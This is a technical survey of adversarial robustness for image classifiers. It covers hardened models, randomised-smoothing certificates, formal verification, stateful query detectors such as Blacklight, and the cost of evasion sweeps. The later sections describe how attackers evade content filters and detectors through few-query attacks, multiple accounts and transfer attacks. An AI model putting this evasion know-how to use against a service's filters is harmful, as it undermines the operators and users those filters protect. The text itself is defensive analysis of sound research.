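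Training a classifier on single-step attacks can leave it vulnerable to attacks with more steps. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a network trained this way correctly labelled 94% of CIFAR-10 pictures under the single-step attack, but at most 82% of unaltered ones. A classifier shouldn't be more accurate under attack. Ten-step PGD reduced the same network's accuracy to 1.5% by the end of training. The network had learned to make single-step attacks fail without moving the decision boundary away from the pictures.

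Robust accuracy can collapse suddenly under single-step training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a robust accuracy of 62% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only from 88% to 85%. A modified single-step method avoided the collapse, scoring 51% at 8/255 under 50 steps of PGD but only 42% under AutoAttack.

The leading CIFAR-10 models take a lot of computation to train. Training the largest took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026). Developers trained it on 300 million different images, nearly all synthetic, because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

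More computation alone is unlikely to solve the problem. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that matching human robustness on CIFAR-10 with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. In a small study, people labelled only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because the rest no longer fitted their original labels. Perfect robust accuracy may therefore be the wrong goal for changes of this size.

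### The best results by late 2026

In July 2026, Bunzel recorded these leaders in RobustBench, which ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Pictures | Budget | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
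| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. The ImageNet budget is 4/255, half the usual 8/255, so the 62.1% is not comparable with the CIFAR-10 figure. Reznik and colleagues confirmed a robust accuracy of 62.3% for another ImageNet network at the same budget, but they used 1,000 pictures, too few to show which network is more robust.

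The newest model in the ranking dated from 2024, so better ones may exist. Habibi and colleagues report a higher figure for CIFAR-10, 76.6% at 8/255, from a network trained without adversarial training whose internal units behave like coupled oscillators. They tested it with a version of AutoAttack that averages over the network's random starting states. But when they attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and tried the resulting pictures on their own network, its accuracy fell to 70.6%. This transfer attack used no information about the target, yet it lowered accuracy more than an attack with full access, which is a warning sign of a weak test. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further. The network's true robust accuracy is at most 70.6%, so it doesn't take the lead.

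Robust accuracy of 75% gives less protection if the attacker can choose the picture. Suppose a seller has ten photographs of the same counterfeit watch, and each independently has a 75.3% chance of withstanding every attack within the budget. The chance that all ten withstand every attack is only 6%. The seller would need full knowledge of the network to find every weak picture, but a sweep could find some of them.

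A classifier that resists small changes measured under one norm may not resist those measured under another. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten hardened CIFAR-10 models under three norms and reports failures that testing under a single norm had missed. But its ℓ∞ budgets went up to 0.3, and Carlini and colleagues note that noise of 0.2 already makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable, so some of the failures may not matter.

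Classifiers built on models that learn from images and captions are much less robust. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) hardened CLIP, one such model, and tested it on datasets it had not been specifically trained on. With a perturbation budget of only 1/255, the best version averaged 38.4% accuracy under attack, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 55.8%.

### When hardening is worth the errors

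Whether an operator should accept a hardened classifier's lower accuracy on unaltered pictures depends on what share of submitted pictures are attacks. On CIFAR-10, the leading hardened model makes 5.9 more errors per 100 unaltered pictures than the best ordinary classifier. If every attack on the ordinary classifier succeeds, the hardened one avoids about 75 errors per 100 attacked pictures. It then makes fewer errors overall only if attacks account for more than 7% of all pictures. The same calculation for ImageNet gives a threshold of 16%.

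Most services face far fewer attacks than that, but the two kinds of error may not be equally harmful. If letting through one attacked picture does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the CIFAR-10 figure drops from 7% to less than 0.1%. Hardening can therefore be worthwhile for an identity check but not for a photo album. To decide, an operator needs a comparison with an ordinary classifier, which Bunzel argues developers seldom publish.

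### Certificates from random noise

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated distance of a picture can change its label, so it covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. Randomised smoothing is the certification method that works best on large networks. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published its standard form in 2019.

The operator makes many copies of the picture and adds fresh random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that label, and p is more than half, the answer can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

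R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function.

The proof works because moving the picture slightly shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same small amount, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. The share of copies with the original label falls fastest when the base classifier's boundary is flat and the picture moves straight towards it. In this worst case, a move of length t lowers the share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the share is 91% at a distance of 0.5, 63% at 1, and one half at 1.16, which is the radius R.

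A radius of 1.16 is small for a photograph. Changing every value of a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture by 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of 12.2, more than ten times the radius, so the certificate doesn't cover it. A change of size 1.16, spread evenly, moves each value by about 0.75/255. The certificate also doesn't cover turning a single black pixel white, which has a size of 1.73.

More noise gives a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. A radius of 12.2 with p at 0.99 would require σ to be 5.2, over five times the full brightness range. With σ at 0.5, the same radius would require p to be within about one part in 10¹³⁰ of 1.

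The operator can't measure p exactly and has to estimate a lower limit from a finite number of copies. Even if all the copies get the same label, the limit depends on how many there are. The next table gives the largest radius the operator can certify in that case, with σ = 0.5, if they accept a 0.1% risk that the certificate is wrong.

| Noisy copies | Lower limit for p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
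| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less than 0.5 to the radius. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per certificate. At 10 milliseconds per copy, the speed assumed for the marketplace filter, certifying one picture would take almost 17 minutes. The operator could use far fewer copies to choose a label, but would then have a weaker certificate or none.

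On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of test pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and others raised this to 71% by removing the noise from each copy with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classifying it. The leading hardened model scores lower under AutoAttack, at 62.1%, but that test allows much larger changes. Changing every value by the test's limit of 4/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 6.1, about twelve times the certified radius.

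### Checking a network by calculation

Formal verification calculates how much a network's output can change when the image changes within a budget, without using random copies of the image. The simplest method tracks the range of every number in the network. It lets each pixel value vary by up to ε, then uses the weights to calculate each layer's ranges from those of the layer before, ending with the label scores. If the correct label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest, no change within the budget can alter the predicted label.

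Such ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose two units in a layer both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but a method that tracks each range separately gives a range of −2 to 2. Exact methods avoid this by checking what happens when each ReLU is on and when it is off. If 40 units could be on or off, there may be about a trillion combinations, and large networks have far more than 40 such units.

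Developers can train networks to make these calculations tighter, though this usually lowers accuracy. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that certified defences of any kind could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the allowed changes were large. Carlini and colleagues point to another limit, which also applies to smoothing. A certificate covers only the picture it was calculated for, so a good result on test pictures doesn't prove anything about the next picture a user uploads.

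### Hidden scores and noisy answers

An operator who lacks the resources to harden a classifier can still reduce what each answer reveals, most simply by withholding confidence scores. This rules out score-based attacks but not label-only ones, because the decision boundary doesn't move. In 2018, withholding scores made the targeted attack by Ilyas and colleagues take about fifty times as many queries, but DPAttack now needs only about 20 labels from a commercial service when the attacker will accept any wrong label. Hiding scores also inconveniences honest customers who use them to decide which pictures a person should check.

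Random noise in the classifier's answers hinders attackers more. Small random changes to each score make finite-difference estimates unreliable but seldom change the top label, except near the boundary. Adding noise to the picture before classification can make the label itself unreliable near the boundary, where a sweep makes most of its queries. One wrong label in a binary search makes the attacker continue in the wrong half of the line. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that randomised models were the most common reason gradient-free attacks failed.

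The attacker can respond by sending more queries. If 30% of the labels near the boundary are wrong, a majority vote over 25 queries gives the right answer 98% of the time. An attack that averages random directions, as HopSkipJump does, needs about six times as many queries for an equally good estimate, because the wrong answers cancel out part of the signal. The extra queries cost money and give more evidence to an operator who compares new queries with earlier ones.

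Noise can also help an attacker who needs only one success. If a classifier labels a banned picture "allowed" in 10% of tries, an attacker who submits it 22 times has about a 90% chance of getting it through at least once. Randomised smoothing largely avoids this problem by classifying many noisy copies of the picture and returning the most common label.

An operator also can't count on keeping the method secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the cryptographic rule that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. They allow only secrets that are easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. Fresh noise for every query qualifies, but a fixed random amount added to every score doesn't, because an attacker who knows what a score should be can subtract that from the score returned and recover the secret.

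## Detecting and pricing the queries of a sweep

An operator who can't prevent every evasion may still catch an attacker during a sweep. The finished adversarial image can look like any other upload, but the attacker usually has to submit many near-copies of it first. A detector that judges each image separately misses this pattern. Stateful detection stores earlier queries and raises an alarm when new ones are too similar to them.

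*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that the average ℓ2 distance between consecutive queries in several sweeps was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between random pairs of ImageNet photographs.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, 2019) introduced the first detector of this kind. A small neural network, the encoder, turns each picture into a code of 256 numbers. The detector averages the distances from the new code to the 50 closest stored codes from the same account. If the average falls below a threshold, the service bans the account and clears its stored queries.

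The detector compares codes because raw pixel distances are easy to inflate. Adding 0.05 to every value of a CIFAR-10 picture only brightens it slightly, but moves it an ℓ2 distance of 2.77. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder to ignore such changes by minimising

‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the codes of a picture and an altered copy of it, and e₃ and e₄ are the codes of two unrelated pictures. The first term pulls the codes of the picture and its copy together, and the second pushes the codes of unrelated pictures apart until they differ by at least m. The alarm threshold is set so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures would trigger the alarm if the training set arrived in random order.

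The Boundary Attack still succeeded every time in a targeted test, but it took 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, so the attacker would have needed about 288 accounts to make one adversarial image. The alarm rate, one per 51 queries, is close to the maximum for a detector that needs 50 stored queries before it can judge the next one. This requirement makes the detector unsuitable against recent attacks such as DPAttack, which needs a median of 39 queries on a research network and about 20 on commercial services. A typical sweep would end before the detector could raise its first alarm.

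Blacklight, the detector by Li and colleagues, can flag a query after just one earlier near-copy. It divides the 255-point brightness scale into bands of 50 steps, so that 120 and 128 count as the same value. It then lays out the values in a row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, or 50 for ImageNet. A cryptographic hash function combines each run with a secret input called a salt and produces a number that looks random. Blacklight keeps 50 of these numbers, chosen by numerical order, as the image's fingerprint. It flags a new query if more than 25 of its numbers match the fingerprint of any earlier query from any account.

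A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 such runs. If the next query in a sweep changes each value by half a step, about 1% of the values move into a different band and roughly 82% of the runs stay the same. The two fingerprints will then share around 40 of their 50 numbers, while those of unrelated pictures share very few.

Searching the store is fast because the detector can look up each number in a table. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet picture with a million others pixel by pixel, but only a few milliseconds to check a fingerprint against 100,000 stored ones. At 32 bytes per number, a fingerprint is 1.6 kilobytes, so the marketplace in the earlier example would need 1.6 gigabytes to store the fingerprints of the million pictures it receives each day.

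On ImageNet, Blacklight flagged 98% of HopSkipJump's queries and 95% of the Boundary Attack's. On average, it first detected HopSkipJump after seven queries and the Boundary Attack after 48. When it rejected every flagged query, none of the five attacks tested succeeded within 100,000 queries. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images.

Li and colleagues also ran the older detector on CIFAR-10, where it flagged less than 2% of the attack queries and 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded. The share of flagged queries is low because each alarm clears the store. Chen and colleagues relied on the ban to make the attack expensive, whereas Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker would continue from another account.

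Li and colleagues simulated faster attacks by keeping only an evenly spaced sample of each sweep's queries. With 50 queries left, Blacklight still detected every sweep from four of the attacks and 89% from the Boundary Attack. With 10 left, its detection rate ranged from 31% to 100%, depending on the attack. These results are only a rough guide to how well it would detect DPAttack, which chooses its queries differently.

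*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) uses a perceptual hash, which, unlike a cryptographic hash, gives similar pictures similar fingerprints. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023), PIHA blurs the picture slightly, discards everything except the hue, adds up the hue values in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels and records how each block compares with its neighbours. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels shrinks to a grid of 32 by 32 blocks, in which faint pixel noise mostly averages out. But software normally gives every grey pixel a hue of zero, so purely grey pictures, such as X-rays, would all get the same fingerprint.

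### Adding the order of the scores

Honest users also submit near-copies. A security camera produces thousands of almost identical stills, and a seller whose photograph the filter has rejected may crop or brighten it and try again. A detector based only on similarity can't distinguish these pictures from the queries of a sweep.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore adds a second check. The detector first groups similar queries, much as Blacklight does but with more randomness in the fingerprints. Once a group has 15 queries, the detector examines the classifier's confidence scores in the order the queries arrived. The operator can do this even if users see only labels.

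The check follows one score, that of the label given to the first picture in the group. In a sweep, each query depends on earlier answers, so the score tends to drift as the attacker approaches the decision boundary. For harmless near-copies, Lee and colleagues expect it to vary without a pattern over time. They test for a pattern with the Ljung–Box statistic, whose standard form is

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ r_k² / (n − k)

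where n is the number of queries and r_k is the correlation between scores that are k queries apart. Take a group of 15 queries and only neighbouring scores, so that k = 1. A correlation of 0.6 gives Q = 6.6, which unrelated scores would reach about 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 gives Q = 1.6, which they would reach about 20% of the time. The detector raises an alarm when this probability is below 2.5%, so it would flag the first group and pass the second.

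For their main test, Lee and colleagues mixed 5,000 dataset pictures with 2,000 camera stills in random order, then inserted the first 50 queries of a sweep. The table gives averages over five attacks.

| Detector | Attack queries flagged, CIFAR-10 | False positive rate, CIFAR-10 | Attack queries flagged, ImageNet | False positive rate, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, usual settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
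| Blacklight, tuned for this test | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Similarity and score order | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Lee and colleagues summarise these results as a true positive rate of up to 1.00 and a false positive rate of at most 0.06. Both rates are per query, and the 0.06 is an average. On ImageNet, the false positive rate ranged from 0.03 to 0.09, depending on the attack.

Lee and colleagues also leave unclear what the 6% is a share of. They first define the false positive rate as the share of harmless queries that the detector flags, but for this test as the share of flagged queries that are harmless. With 7,000 harmless pictures and 50 attack queries, the first definition gives 420 false alarms and the second about three. Blacklight's results fit the first definition better. The stills made up 29% of the harmless pictures, and in another test Blacklight flagged nearly every sequence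 of stills, which would account for most of its 31% and 42% false positive rates.

Shuffling the stills also made the test easier for the new detector, because it removed any natural pattern in their scores, such as a gradual change as daylight fades, while the attack queries stayed in order. Another test partly addresses this problem by using successive stills. For each dataset, Lee and colleagues built 100 attack sequences and 300 harmless ones, of 50 queries each. The new detector flagged every attack sequence and no harmless one. Blacklight, with its usual settings, flagged 197 of the harmless sequences on CIFAR-10 and 190 on ImageNet.

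The detector needed up to about 20 queries on average to identify a sweep on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. DPAttack used a median of 39 queries on ImageNet, so many of its sweeps could finish before the detector identifies them. Lee and colleagues did not test this.

### How many alarms are right

A false positive rate of 6% sounds low, but attackers are rare. Suppose a service has 100,000 honest users and 10 attackers, and its detector catches all 10 but also flags 6% of the honest users. It then flags 6,010 people, and only 10 of the flags are right. In general, the share of correct flags is

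πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of users who are attackers, t is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. The next table shows how low f has to be for the same users.

| False positive rate | Honest users flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6,000 | 10 of 6,010 (0.2%) |
| 2% | 2,000 | 10 of 2,010 (0.5%) |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 of 110 (9%) |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10 of 20 (50%) |

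The calculation treats 6% as a rate per user, but Lee and colleagues measured it per query. If each query had an independent 6% chance of a false alarm, a user who submitted 20 pictures would have a 71% chance of at least one. In practice, false alarms cluster among users who send similar pictures, so they would affect fewer people, but some of those people would get them constantly. The perfect result on harmless sequences is unlikely to hold for such users. When Lee and colleagues chose their 2.5% threshold, the score check wrongly flagged 2% of harmless sequences.

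Some kinds of picture cause many more false alarms. Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tested AdvQDet, a recent detector that compares codes from a version of CLIP's image encoder, on German traffic signs. At one similarity threshold, it raised false alarms on 91% of the 30 km/h signs and all 60 of the 20 km/h signs. At a stricter threshold, these rates fell to 32% and 33%, but the rate for 80 km/h signs was still 73%. AdvQDet answers a flagged query with the label of the most similar stored picture, so a false match between signs with different speed limits can give an honest user the wrong limit.

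Fewer false alarms generally mean fewer detections. Hooda and colleagues proved an upper limit on the detection rate that falls as the permitted false positive rate falls. The limit is loose because it stays near 100% as long as the queries in a sweep are much closer together than ordinary pictures are, as Li and colleagues found them to be. Hooda and colleagues' experiments are more informative than the limit. With both Blacklight and PIHA, catching more attack queries always meant flagging more ordinary pictures, in collections of 100,000 to a million.

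An operator can instead look for more evidence before acting. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links similar queries in a graph and uses the graph's shape to filter out false alarms. The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the service responds. With the detector in the first row of the table, a service that bans everyone it flags shuts out 6,000 honest users. Li and colleagues prefer to reject only the flagged query, so an honest user loses only one answer and the attacker still doesn't get the information.

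### What each query costs the attacker

Even without comparing pictures, a service can make a sweep expensive through the penalties it already imposes. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a content filter treats its two answers very differently. A picture labelled "allowed" simply goes online, while one labelled "banned" may lead to a review or a suspended account. They write the attacker's cost as

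cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Q_total is the number of queries, and c₀ is the basic cost of each, such as a fee. Q_flagged is the number of queries that get the label the attacker wants to avoid, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each of those. "Flagged" refers to the classifier's own label, so the cost model applies even if the service has no stateful detector. *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2026) also treats some labels as more costly than others.

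Debenedetti and colleagues measured the share of queries flagged during existing attacks on ResNet-50, treating each picture's original ImageNet label as the one the attacker must avoid. The fees in the table assume $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the price Google Cloud Vision charged in 2019.

| Attack | Distance to reach | Median flagged queries | Share of all queries | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 of 10 | 4,975 | 51% | $14.60 |
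| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 of 10 | 3,843 | 84% | $6.83 |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 of 10 | 1,528 | 53% | $4.31 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 of 10 | 953 | 54% | $2.63 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 1,789 | 50% | $5.39 |
| RayS | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 244 | 74% | $0.49 |

Several shares are close to half because most of these queries lie right beside the boundary.

Suppose the service suspends an account after ten flagged queries and a new account costs the attacker $10, so each flag costs $1. RayS then costs $244 in accounts and 49 cents in fees. A recent attack that needs 20 queries would cost $20 in accounts even if the filter flagged every one. To restore the old level of protection, the operator would have to make each flag much more expensive.

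The marketplace filter flags about 21,000 pictures a day, and roughly 20,000 of them show permitted goods, so if one flag led to a suspension, nearly all the suspended sellers would be honest. Suspending sellers only after several flags works better. An honest seller's picture has about a 2% chance of a false flag, so if the mistakes are independent, fewer than one honest seller in a thousand will get three or more flags on ten pictures. If the filter flags half of an attacker's queries, ten queries will produce at least three flags about 95% of the time. But the mistakes aren't always independent. Someone who sells toy guns, for example, may get a flag on every photograph.

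Stateful detection can also raise the price of an attack. Chen and colleagues calculated the cost of their strongest attack for an attacker who avoids every alarm. If the service stored each user's last 10,000 queries, the attack would need about 970,000 queries and cost $1,500 in fees, compared with $20 without the detector. If the service stored queries for 100 hours instead, the attack would take over a year. These estimates assume that the attacker uses only one account.

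### Rate limits and multiple accounts

A rate limit caps how many queries an account can submit in a given time. It requires no stored pictures and can't misclassify a harmless picture as an attack. According to Chen and colleagues, Google Cloud Vision allowed 1,800 queries a minute per user in 2019. At that rate, the 1.2 million queries the Boundary Attack needed to converge would take about 11 hours, but 20 queries would take less than a second.

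A limit low enough to slow a 20-query sweep would inconvenience ordinary customers. If the marketplace allowed each seller ten checks a day, the sweep would take two days, but a shop with 200 new products would need 20 days to check them all. The operator could limit only repeated checks of similar pictures, but would then need stateful detection to recognise them.

Rate limits, flag counts and per-account detectors weaken when an attacker uses several accounts. An attacker with 20 accounts can submit one query from each and never come near a limit. Li and colleagues cite measurements showing that online attackers commonly control many fake accounts. Requiring a phone number or a payment card makes each account more expensive, but also makes it harder for honest people to join the service. Blacklight avoids the problem by comparing queries across all accounts, but it may match pictures from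 unconnected users who photograph the same product.

### Attacks that monitoring misses

Stateful detection can't catch a transfer attack if the attacker sends the real service only the finished picture. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend combining their detector with training on adversarial examples made for other models. On CIFAR-10, such training cut the success rate of single-step transfer attacks from 74% to 14%, but raised the error rate on unaltered pictures from 8% to 15%. Monitoring also fails if the classifier runs on the attacker's own phone or computer, because the operator never sees the queries.

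An attacker who will accept an error on any picture doesn't need to submit near-copies of one picture. Chen and colleagues' classifier was right 92% of the time, so such an attacker would find an error after about 13 unaltered pictures on average.

Ali and colleagues report that researchers have also defeated published detectors with attacks designed for them. Debenedetti and colleagues and Salmani and colleagues have lowered the number of flagged queries or the total cost of a sweep. Combining defences can help. Ali and colleagues found that randomly cropping each picture before processing it cut one attack's success rate against AdvQDet from 75.5% to 49%, at a budget of 0.09. When Lee and colleagues tested their own detector's similarity check against an earlier adaptive attack, the attack failed on all 20 pictures from each dataset, though with so few pictures its true success rate could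 still be as high as 14%.

### The privacy cost of stored queries

A detector can recognise a slow sweep only if it still stores fingerprints of the earlier queries. Li and colleagues suggest clearing these about once a day to save space, and estimate that an attacker who stopped at every rejection and resumed after the next reset would need about three years to complete a HopSkipJump attack on a CIFAR-10 picture. A sweep of 39 queries at the same pace would take less than six weeks. Keeping fingerprints for several months would allow the detector to recognise such a sweep, but the service would hold a long record of what its honest users had submitted, which might include identity photographs or medical scans.

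The record is less sensitive if it contains only fingerprints. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found that perceptual hashes used in practice largely withstood attempts to reconstruct the original picture, although earlier studies had concluded the opposite. Blacklight's cryptographic hashes should be even harder to reverse, and an outsider can't test guesses against them without the salt.

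A fingerprint can still reveal information even if nobody reconstructs the picture. An employee with access to the store and the salt could compute the fingerprint of a known photograph and check whether anyone had submitted it. If the store also records account names, which the service needs in order to ban an attacker, the employee would learn who submitted it.
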